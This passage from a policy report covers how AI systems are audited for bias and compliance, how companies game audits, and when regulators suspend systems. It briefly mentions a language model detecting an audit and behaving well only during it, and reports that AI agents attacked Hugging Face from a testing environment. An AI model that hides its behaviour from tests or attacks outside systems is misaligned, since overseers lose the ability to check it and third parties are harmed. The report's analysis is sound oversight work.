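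Recurring audit errors can also let faulty systems keep passing. A 60% detection rate could mean that the audit always catches the same 60% of faulty systems and always misses the other 40%, for instance because a language model detects the test and behaves well during it. In that case, repeating the audit for ten years would still miss that 40%.

The audit that confirms a failure should therefore change whatever might have gone wrong in the first audit. It needs new applications, since auditing the same records again adds little evidence. A second auditor could also rebuild the results from the raw log, or use another method to test the same requirement.

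### Testing by betting

Yearly audits waste information, because an employer collects new outcomes every week. But if an auditor runs an ordinary significance test every week, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and even a fair tool will eventually show a "significant" gap.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that allows an auditor to look as often as they like. The auditor plays a game against the claim that the tool selects both groups at the same rate:

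1. Start with 1 unit of imaginary money.
2. Before seeing the next pair of results, for one man and one woman, choose a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive stake bets that the tool favours men, and a negative one that it favours women.
3. Count a selected applicant as 1 and a rejected one as 0, and multiply the money by 1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result).
4. If the money reaches 20, stop and conclude that the tool treats the groups differently. Otherwise, go on to the next pair.

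With a stake of 0.3, if the tool selects only the man in a pair, 1 unit grows to 1.3. If it selects only the woman in the next pair, the money drops to 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. If both applicants get the same result, the amount doesn't change.

If the tool is fair, no choice of stakes makes money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the money ever reaching 20 times its starting amount is at most 1 in 20, no matter how many times the auditor looks. For a false alarm rate of α, the target is 1/α times the starting amount. If the tool is biased, the auditor can make money by betting in the right direction. The auditor starts with a stake of zero and uses earlier pairs to estimate that direction.

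The number of pairs needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. If Δ is the difference between the two selection rates, the average number is at most roughly proportional to:

(1/Δ²) × log(1/(αΔ²))

Halving the gap therefore requires at least four times as much data. For selection rates of 50% and 35%, the betting score with a constant stake of 0.3 would reach 20 after about 130 pairs on average. An auditor who had to learn the right stake would need more pairs.

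This shows that the rates differ, but not that the ratio is below 0.8. Chugg and colleagues give a version that tolerates a gap up to a chosen size, and the same idea would work for the four-fifths rule if the auditor bet on 0.8 × the man's result minus the woman's. But each bet would then make much less profit, so even with the best constant stake, the auditor would need more than 900 pairs to prove that this tool's ratio is below 0.8. That is a lot of applications for a small employer, and far more than the 100 men and 100 women in a single audit, which therefore provides only weak evidence.

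Chugg and colleagues compared betting with conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. One conventional approach was to test each new batch of results at the usual threshold. In the few cases where this was faster than betting, it wrongly flagged fair models as unfair more than half the time. Making the threshold stricter after every batch controlled the false alarms but took longer to catch unfair models. The researchers also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, as a software update might, and betting still kept false alarms within the limit.

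An auditor who uses betting isn't guaranteed to catch a gap that opens and later closes, and a provider could exploit this. Betting also can't correct a flawed log, since the auditor would be betting on the wrong results.

### A third verdict

A test can also end without a clear answer. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit with three possible verdicts: compliant, non-compliant and inconclusive. After each answer from the model, the auditor checks whether the results so far better fit a gap of at most five percentage points or a larger one. The audit stops once one fits sufficiently better than the other. If neither does after 4,000 queries, or when the test cases run out, the verdict is inconclusive.

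The researchers tried this on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with 20 runs for each. In one dataset, the models gave the favourable prediction to men and women at rates 17 percentage points apart. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers needed about 200 queries on average and were right every time. In another dataset, where the gaps were about 9 points, the audits took about 2,400 queries, and more than a quarter of the runs were inconclusive.

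Auditors who could also see the model's internal score before it became a probability needed about 700 queries instead of 2,400. But they were testing for a gap in those scores, which is not quite the same as a gap in decisions.

The method had much more trouble with a measure that covers only people who actually earned more than $50,000. Two models exceeded the limit on this measure, with gaps of about 8 points, but 70% to 80% of the runs were inconclusive. Extra access made no consistent difference. No run wrongly cleared a non-compliant model, and only one compliant model ever failed, in 10% of its runs. An ordinary test that used all 3,362 available cases was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had used the same cases to define the right answer.

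A law on repeated failure would benefit from letting auditors return an inconclusive verdict. Otherwise, an auditor with a tiny sample has to fail a system with a ratio of 0.79 and pass one with a ratio of 0.81, when neither verdict is justified. The law would also have to specify what follows an inconclusive verdict, because a provider that expects to fail would prefer one. The auditor could wait for more data if the applicant pool is small, but the result should count as a failure if the provider is withholding data.

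### How a company can manage its results

A provider that knows the audit covers the version of its tool used in January can restore an older, fairer version in December and switch back in February. If the auditor accepts whatever records the provider sends, the provider can send only those from its best months or clients. Invented test data leave even more room for choice. Cen and Alur note that New York at least requires the published summary to explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how they obtained the test data.

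A provider can also change what the audit measures. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this. A provider can keep the same measure but add or remove groups until the result looks good, or it can try several measures and report only the one that the system passes. The paper demonstrates both on real data, including a US survey of medical spending with 134 yes-or-no characteristics that could each define a pair of groups.

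A provider can exploit the corrections that prevent false alarms by adding groups to the audit. Suppose a tool disadvantages women, and chance would produce a gap that large only 1% of the time. Tested alone, the gap is significant at the 5% level. If the provider adds nine irrelevant comparisons, such as left-handed against right-handed applicants, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.5% and the gap is no longer significant.

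The best defence against this is to register the groups, measure, period and method of correction before anyone sees the results, as researchers do for clinical trials. Meding and Hagendorff expect such precautions to help against adding or removing groups, but say defences against switching measures are "still in their infancy". A legislature can reduce the problem by choosing the measure itself.

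If a provider redefines "selected" after its first failure, it can argue that the second failure is of a different requirement and that the count should restart. A provider or government agency might also reclassify the system so that the audit rule no longer applies. A rule on persistent failure should therefore require the auditor to calculate the result under both the old and new definitions, and to count earlier failures against any successor system that does the same job.

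### Testing audits against gaming

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that manipulates its reports over 12 rounds, which represent six years of twice-yearly reporting modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. In each round, the company reports a figure between 0 and 1 and the number of people that figure covers. In some rounds, the auditor compares the reported figure with the true one and flags the report if the gap is larger than the statistical margin of error.

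That margin shrinks as the sample grows. For a reported figure of 0.5 and a sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or about 0.03 for 1,000 people and 0.10 for 100. A company that exaggerates by 0.05 will therefore fail with a sample of 1,000 but pass with a sample of 100.

The table shows how each of the company's five tactics fared over 30 runs against an auditor who checks every third round on a schedule the company knows.

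| Tactic | What the company reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exaggeration | The true figure plus 0.05 | Caught at the first audit |
| Cherry-picking | The highest of five plausible estimates | Usually caught at the first or second audit |
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | Caught late, and sometimes not at all |
| Shrinking the sample | The true figure plus 0.05, for 100 people instead of 1,000 | Never caught |
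| Honesty only when audited | The true figure in audited rounds, plus 0.05 in the others | Never caught |

Two safeguards defeated the tactics that this auditor never caught. The first was a minimum sample of 500 people, which exposed the shrunken samples at the first audit. The second was to choose the audited rounds at random and keep them secret. Secrecy was necessary because a company that knew the random schedule could still be honest only in the audited rounds. With a secret schedule, the auditor caught the company in every run, whether it exaggerated all the time or tried to guess which rounds would not be audited.

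Auditing more often after a suspicious result helped against only some kinds of manipulation. Against constant exaggeration, it halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with the fixed schedule. When the company shrank its samples, the auditor noticed a suspicious gap and increased its audits from two to eight, but still couldn't flag the company because every sample was too small. The method had no effect on a company that was honest in the scheduled audits, because the auditor never saw anything suspicious.

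A minimum sample requirement also fails honest employers with few applicants, so a law would need to let them build up data over a longer period. Honest companies can also fail by chance when audits are repeated. When Burnat and Davidson added ordinary sampling error to honest reports, the auditor flagged 16.5% of companies at least once in four scheduled audits. Correcting for the number of audits cut this to 4%, but raised the average time to catch cherry-picking from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

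These results show which audit designs a given tactic can defeat, but they don't measure how often companies use it. Catching a real company would probably be harder, because the simulated auditor knows the true figure exactly and real auditors don't. The simulation also has no penalties, and the simulated company never changes its tactic after getting caught. A real company facing suspension would have more reason to cheat and could change tactics after its first failure.

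## From a failed audit to stricter rules and suspension

Once an audit confirms that an AI system fails a requirement, a regulator can set a deadline for repairs, order more audits, limit how people use the system, suspend it or withdraw it. Few AI laws put these steps in order. The sequence below is one reasonable order, based on rules from older fields.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it | What ends it |
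|---|---|---|
| Corrective action by a deadline | One adverse finding | A check that the repair works |
| Larger or more frequent audits | A second failure, a missed deadline or an inconclusive result | Several clean audits in a row |
| Limits on use | A confirmed failure that mainly affects certain people, places or tasks | A clean audit of the restricted use |
| Suspension | Persistent failure confirmed by a larger audit, or immediate serious danger | A new check, followed by a period of closer supervision |
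| Withdrawal | No working repair by the end of the suspension, or falsified evidence | Nothing in the rules |

The garden centre chain's hiring tool failed in January with an impact ratio of 0.70, and its provider got a deadline. If the tool had failed again in July, the regulator could have ordered a larger audit by a different auditor to check whether the result was due to chance. If that audit had confirmed the problem, the chain could have kept using the tool to sort applications, but only if a recruiter read every application it rejected. Suspension would have followed if the next audit had shown the same bias or if the chain had ignored this restriction.

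Limiting how a system is used can prevent most of the harm and keep most of the benefit. If software misreads scans from one brand of scanner, a hospital can keep using it with other brands. But limits require supervision, and a recruiter who has to review 3,000 rejected applications may not read them carefully.

### When danger justifies skipping steps

Waiting for a second failure before suspending an AI system protects good systems from a mistaken audit result, but people may die before the second audit. A regulator should suspend the system immediately if serious and irreversible harm is likely before a slower step could prevent it.

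A suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent ban because it is temporary. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an update has damaged a hospital's scan-reading software, and that damaged software would miss ten tumours a week that doctors would have caught. Leaving it on would mean three missed tumours a week on average. If switching it off would slow the hospital enough to delay two diagnoses a week, suspension is the better choice. If the chance of damage were only 10%, the average would be one missed tumour a week, and it would make more sense to keep the software and have a doctor check its results.

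Falsified evidence also justifies skipping steps, because a regulator that has caught a provider altering its logs can't rely on that provider's records to confirm a repair.

### How other fields escalate

The best-known theory of escalation is in *Responsive regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which arranges sanctions in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties, with the suspension and loss of a licence at the top. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* summarises the model as always starting at the bottom and using coercion only as a last resort. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Braithwaite, 2007) argues that a legitimate authority can win compliance in most cases without using coercion, because people know that it could.

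The intermediate steps also make the threat of suspension more believable. If a regulator's only sanction is to shut down a product that thousands of businesses need, its provider can reasonably bet that the regulator won't do it.

The pyramid gives officials a lot of discretion, though. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved difficult in practice, and suggests that the idea appeals to regulators partly because it endorses their professional autonomy. Officials with that autonomy could spend years trying to persuade a large AI developer while fining a small one. Starting with persuasion would also be a mistake in an emergency.

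Factory inspection leaves much less to discretion. Under the international standard ISO 2859-1, an inspector tests a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough faulty items. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out what happens after repeated rejections:

1. If the inspector rejects two batches out of five or fewer in a row, inspection switches from normal to tightened.
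2. If the next five batches in a row pass the tightened inspection, it returns to normal.
3. If five batches fail while inspection is tightened, inspection stops.

In the last step, "inspection stops" means that the buyer no longer accepts the goods. A related US defence standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, allows the government to refuse a product until the supplier has eliminated the causes of the faults. Sampling resumes at the tightened stage.

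Tightening an inspection usually means allowing fewer faults in the same number of items. Suppose an inspector tests 125 items from a batch and normally accepts it if no more than three are faulty, but allows only two under tightened inspection. A batch in which 3% of items are faulty would pass 48% of normal inspections and 27% of tightened ones. With only 1% faulty, it would pass 96% of normal inspections and 87% of tightened ones. Tightened inspection therefore also rejects more batches from good suppliers, which is a reason to let them return to normal inspection after several batches in a row pass.

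Copying these numbers into a law on AI would be a mistake because a factory may deliver several batches a day, while seven failed audits (two to tighten inspection and five to stop it) would take seven years if the audits were annual. Automatic switching is still useful because a provider knows in advance what a second failure will lead to. The rules also reward good results. The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a way for consistently good suppliers to move from normal inspection to having some batches skipped. An AI law could similarly allow a longer gap between audits after several clean ones if the software had not changed much.

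The bodies that certify companies' management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1 have a rule closer to the one proposed for AI. According to BSI's *Understanding the status of your certification*, a certifier may suspend a client whose system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet the requirements. *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, from the certifier DNV, uses the wording "persistently and seriously". "Or" is the better word for an AI law because "and", read literally, would rule out suspension after a single very serious failure.

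DNV's examples of such failure include an inadequate response to earlier findings. DNV can also suspend a client that doesn't allow scheduled audits, so companies can't avoid a bad result by refusing the check. Suspension is always temporary and ends in restoration or withdrawal of the certificate. QSERC, a small certifier, sets a limit of six months in its *Suspension, Withdrawal or Reduction of Scope*. After that, the client loses the certificate or keeps it only for the parts that comply. A time limit prevents a suspension from becoming a permanent ban that nobody has had to justify. But a company that loses its certificate can keep trading unless a law or a customer requires one.

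### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines fixed steps with judgement. It grades each problem at a reactor green, white, yellow or red, in increasing order of safety importance, and the grades determine which of five columns the reactor is in. The table is based on the inspection manual the NRC (2026) issued in May.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Main response |
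|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green findings, or white ones the operator found itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | White findings from other sources | Extra inspection of how the operator analysed the causes |
| 3 | One yellow finding | Broader inspection, including how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow findings or one red | Wide inspection, an outside review of safety culture and written commitments, with a shutdown order possible |
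| 5 | No reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Shutdown order |

The columns depend on both the number and seriousness of findings, so one red finding has the same effect as several yellow ones. A reactor would normally be in Column 4 before the NRC considers Column 5, but the manual doesn't require this. One example of unacceptable performance is a pattern of managers failing to stop serious problems from recurring. Repeated failure is therefore evidence that the regulator can no longer trust the operator, but no set number of failures triggers a shutdown.

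The exception in Column 1 would be worth copying. An operator that finds a white problem itself must still analyse and correct it, but stays in the lowest column. A similar rule for AI would give providers a reason to look for bias between audits, which they might otherwise avoid doing.

Only three US reactors stayed in Column 1 throughout the system's first 56 quarters, or 14 years, according to *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* (Lochbaum, 2015). A first step up in oversight was therefore fairly ordinary, and operators could recover from it. This doesn't prove that the system made reactors safer, and copying it for AI would be expensive. The NRC has inspectors based at reactors, while an AI regulator might be responsible for thousands of products and visit none of them in a typical year.

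### Who decides, and how an appeal works

The auditor should report a failure, and a public authority should decide what follows. An auditor who could close a client's business would face even more pressure to be lenient than one who only writes a report. The authority also has to weigh things the auditor may not have examined, such as whether hospitals using the system have an alternative. A single official can reasonably set a repair deadline, but a suspension should need approval from someone who did not run the investigation.

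In an emergency, a regulator can issue the order first and hold the hearing afterward. US law on medical devices, including those with AI, is a good model. If the Food and Drug Administration finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires it to order an immediate stop to distribution and tell hospitals to stop using the device. The company can then have an informal hearing within ten days, before the agency decides whether to order a recall.

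A provider should be able to appeal both the measurements and the choice of sanction, which requires access to the auditor's data and calculations. For example, a provider might show that the auditor had counted withdrawn applications as rejections, or that a limit on use would have been enough.

Lawmakers must also decide whether a suspension stays in force during an appeal. If every appeal automatically lifted the suspension, any provider could keep selling for months just by appealing, but a small company might go bankrupt before winning its case if suspensions always stayed in force. One workable compromise is to keep a suspension in force when it is based on immediate danger, and to let a court or tribunal pause any other suspension if the provider has a strong case.

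### What a system must show to return

When a regulator suspends a system, it should set the conditions for reinstatement so that the provider knows what to fix. For a reactor in Column 4, the NRC puts the operator's commitments in a letter and wants them to be "as clear and objective as possible". The reactor stays in that column until inspectors confirm that the operator has met those commitments, even if no findings remain open.

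When an AI system fails an audit, its provider should identify the cause and show that the repair removed it. A new audit should then test the system against the requirement it failed and measure its overall accuracy.

A suspended system makes no real decisions for the new audit to examine. The repaired tool is therefore run in "shadow mode", where it scores real applications but recruiters decide without seeing the scores. The auditor can then calculate the impact ratio from the scores without anyone losing a job because of them.

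Shadow mode takes time. The garden centre chain receives 1,000 applications from each sex every six months, and its tool passes about 20% of them. The longer the auditor waits, the fewer mistakes it makes by using a simple pass mark of 0.80.

| Time in shadow mode | Repaired tool (true ratio 1) wrongly kept out | Unrepaired tool (true ratio 0.70) wrongly let back |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 8% | 17% |
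| Six months | 1% | 9% |

Even after six months, about one unrepaired tool in eleven would return to use. Reinstatement should therefore begin with closer supervision. The NRC expects a badly performing reactor will usually need more than several quarters to improve, and it can continue extra oversight for up to two years after closing the original findings. An AI provider could be audited every three months for the first year, with suspension resuming automatically if the same failure reappeared.

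### Who can stop an AI system in the European Union

The AI Act uses some of these words differently. "Withdrawal" prevents further supply of a system, while a "recall" returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool after its withdrawal, unless the authority also ordered a recall.

The table covers the main powers and duties in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

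| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Is repeated failure needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Provider | Must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system it has reason to think doesn't comply | No |
| 26 | Deployer | Must suspend use if following the instructions may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | No |
| 44 | Certifying body | Must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate of a system that no longer meets the requirements | No, but the provider can avoid this by fixing the system in time |
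| 79 | National authority | Must order repair, withdrawal or recall of a non-compliant system, then restrict or ban it if the response is inadequate | No, but a ban follows a missed deadline |
| 82 | National authority | Must order action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still a risk | No |
| 83 | National authority | Must restrict, ban, withdraw or recall a high-risk system if certain formal faults persist | The fault must continue after an order to fix it |
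| 93 | European Commission | May ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No |

None of these articles requires two failed audits. Article 83 comes closest. It covers formal faults such as a missing safety mark, declaration or registration. The authority must first give the provider time to correct the fault, then act against the system if the fault persists. The route from persistent failure to a ban is clearer for a missing document than for a bad impact ratio.

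Article 79 would be the main route for a biased hiring tool. A national authority that has sufficient reason to think a system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk must evaluate it. A failed audit or a complaint could be such a reason. If the system doesn't comply, the authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the law for that type of product requires it. If the response is inadequate, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

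Three weeks is enough to switch off a faulty feature, but not to retrain a model and collect evidence that the repair worked. Many providers would have to take the system off the market or accept limits while they repaired it. The Act has no general procedure for returning a system to the market after a ban under this article, so the authority would have to set its own conditions.

A ban in one country can lead to restrictions across the EU. Other national authorities and the Commission have three months to object, and if none does, the ban counts as justified. If one objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notice. If it upholds the ban, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures.

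Under the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement, the authority must give the provider its exact reasons, explain how to appeal, and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. It can act without waiting if the matter is urgent. Certifying bodies must also give reasons and have an appeal procedure.

Under Article 82, a clean audit doesn't guarantee that a system can stay on the market. An authority can find that a fully compliant system still endangers people and require the provider to remove the danger. This is a sensible safeguard when the tests may have missed something, but it weakens the promise that a provider who passes can keep its system on the market.

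The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and for AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine. The procedure in the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) resembles a short enforcement pyramid. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case. Before finding a company non-compliant, it must share its preliminary findings and give the company access to the file. It can then order changes by a deadline and impose a fine.

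If a company continues to disobey, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. A daily penalty suits persistent failure because the total grows until the company complies. The company can challenge the penalty at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

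Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model take measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and for this the article requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

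This power has applied since August 2026, but the high-risk requirements for hiring tools have yet to take effect.

### Who can stop one in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 79. A federal rule requires government agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but the rule doesn't cover private companies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose use of AI is deceptive or unfair. To prove unfairness, it must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A failed audit could help prove this but wouldn't be enough by itself, and the FTC doesn't need to wait for a second failure. After an administrative trial, it can order the company to stop, and the company can appeal to a federal court. Breaking a final order can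 cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

Many companies settle instead, and a settlement can combine required testing with a duty to stop using the system. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid banned most of its use of facial recognition for five years. If the chain uses similar technology after that, it must test it regularly and stop using it if it can't control the risks to consumers. This is close to the rule that most AI laws lack, but it binds only one company and was imposed only after the harm had occurred.

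Permits for driverless cars give a regulator much stronger control. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test its cars or offer them to the public. The department can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety. The suspension has no fixed length, and the company must satisfy the department before it can resume operating. In 2025 the department proposed steps short of suspension, such as limiting how many cars a company can run and where they can drive.

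When a system needs a permit, the company must show that it is safe enough to operate. Most AI systems need no permit, so an authority that wants to stop one must usually prove that the system breaks the law. To make suspension quick, a legislature could require permits for a few dangerous uses, but requiring one for every hiring tool would probably overwhelm the regulator.

### Systems that are hard to switch off

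A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours. If it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and the developer can't disable the copies or even count them. A suspension order could still require the developer to stop distributing the files and to ask hosting sites to remove them. Hospitals and employers would probably stop using the model, because a regulator can find and fine them, but the order would have almost no effect on a criminal who already had the files.

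The European Union acknowledges part of this problem in the preamble to its 2026 amendments. If someone gets around a system's safeguards against fake intimate images, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. Demanding an impossible recall would be pointless, but this limit lets a developer reduce its later duties by giving up control at release. Because suspension works badly for downloadable models, they need stricter checks before release.

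Enforcement becomes even harder when users modify a model. If a recruitment firm downloads a general-purpose model and adapts it to rank applicants, the AI Act can treat the firm as the provider of a new high-risk system. A regulator may then have to pursue many small firms, each with a slightly different version of the same flaw.

Suspending a model that other companies use in their products is easy, but it may cause a lot of damage. Suppose 300 products rely on one model, and one of them, a hiring tool, keeps failing its bias audits. If the fault comes from how the tool's provider uses the model, suspending the tool is enough. Suspending the model would stop the other 299 products too, perhaps including software that a hospital needs. If the fault is in the model itself, the regulator could first ban new sales and dangerous uses, then give existing customers deadlines for switching to another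 model.

To do this, the regulator must know which products contain the model. The AI Act helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Customers can also prepare by keeping an older version or a second supplier ready, but the replacement needs its own valid audit. Otherwise, a company could respond to a suspension by returning to a version with a different fault.

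Taking a model off the market may not stop its developer from using it internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, and the AI Act largely excludes research and testing before a model's release. A suspension meant to prevent that kind of harm would have to cover internal use as well as sales.

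## What happened when AI systems had to stop

The closest thing to a general rule that AI must comply or stop applies to the US government's own systems. The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards around their most consequential AI. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies operate. If a system still lacked the safeguards on 3 April 2026, the agency had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

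### What M-25-21 requires

The rule covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, safety or access to housing, credit and jobs. A system can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, face matching by law enforcement, screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting benefit fraud. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow this part of it.

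Each high-impact use needs seven practices:

1. Testing before deployment that reflects the results expected in real use.
2. A written impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews and the official accepting the risk signs.
3. Monitoring for harm and for changes in the system or its setting.
4. Training for the staff who operate the system.
5. Human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
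6. A human review and a chance to appeal for people the system affects, where appropriate.
7. A way for users and the public to give feedback.

The agency checks itself and sets its own schedule for reassessment, so none of this amounts to a recurring outside audit. The memorandum also has no pass mark, so an agency could test a face-matching app, find that it works badly for women, write down how it plans to manage the problem, and keep using the app once an official signs off.

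A second, vaguer duty concerns results. An agency must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that isn't "performing at an appropriate level" until the agency has fixed the problem, and must withdraw the AI if it can't properly reduce the risks. Neither step requires a second failure, but the agency decides what level is appropriate. OMB can ask for the agency's documents, but the memorandum gives the public no rights.

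An agency can also keep a system running without all seven practices. It can determine in writing that a use on the list of those presumed high-impact is not high-impact. It can run the system as a pilot of limited scale and duration, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. That officer can also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or interfere with critical operations, subject to renewal every year. The officer who grants these certificates and waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to want the system in use.

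### The April deadline

FedScoop, which covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives the main results.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
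| State | Retired one pilot, and listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as not done |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had one deployed high-impact use that didn't yet meet the requirements |
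| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Gave no reply and posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs is the best example of the rule working as intended. The department took four uses out of service and kept 90 other high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Switching off all 90 would not have helped patients. For each use it kept, the department filled in nine fields about safeguards. These entries show that it reported on the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell from them whether the safeguards work.

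NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each had a high-impact system that was in use and incomplete after the deadline. The memorandum required each agency to switch its system off unless a waiver or the pilot exemption covered it.

Reclassification is harder to judge. The Department of Energy had listed Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It is quite plausible that nobody there was using its output as a principal basis for decisions about people, in which case the first label was wrong. But relabelling a system is also far easier than testing it or doing without it, so the rule gives agencies an incentive to find such mistakes just before a deadline.

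Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found only one in force, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool didn't need the waiver because the Department of Energy had already classified it as not high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a system has little reason to ask for a waiver, which it would have to renew every year and report to OMB.

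### Later evidence from the agencies

A strict reading of the rule would have affected the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) most. In January, DHS listed 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had initially presumed were high-impact but later determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, monitoring for harm, a fail-safe or an appeal process.

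AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), an outside compilation of the agencies' lists, counts 445 high-impact uses across the whole government and 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then exempted. DHS would account for about two-fifths of those exemptions.

DHS posted its updated inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the safeguards by then. Quinn Anex-Ries of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July. The memorandum has no grace period, so any system that lacked the required practices should have been off for those months.

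Agencies relabelled some systems instead. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a licence plate tool that had been in operation since September 2025 back to pilot status, also without giving a reason. It deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so the new label could let ICE keep using the tool as before.

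By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration raised its classification of a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but considered an appeal process not applicable.

DHS also retired four AI uses, two of them high-impact tools at ICE. The first, Hurricane Score, had been in use since February 2019 and rated people with pending immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The second, a résumé screener built on OpenAI's GPT-4, went into use in January 2026 while ICE was still doing its pre-deployment testing, and was retired by July. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI screening tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but FedScoop couldn't establish whether it was the same tool.

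No public explanation connects either retirement to M-25-21. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended. ICE may have dropped the tool because the deadline would have forced it to write documentation it didn't want to produce, or because it no longer had a use for the tool. Without a stated reason, other agencies can't learn from the stop, and ICE can bring back something similar without showing that it has fixed a fault.

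Other agencies were further behind. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that in January the FBI had nine high-impact AI uses deployed and had completed none of the required practices for them. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, still hadn't posted an update in August. The FBI's chief AI officer described a review board that tests each use, so the bureau may have done more than it has published.

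Inspectors looked at five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found testing documents for only one, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). Staff said they had done the checks but hadn't prioritized documenting them. The agency then promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to complete them or stop using the systems.

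What counts as high-impact is also disputed. In April the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general pointed to a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which the agency had left out of its inventory. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model would flag loans as potentially fraudulent. The memorandum lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact, so the inspector general seems to have the stronger case.

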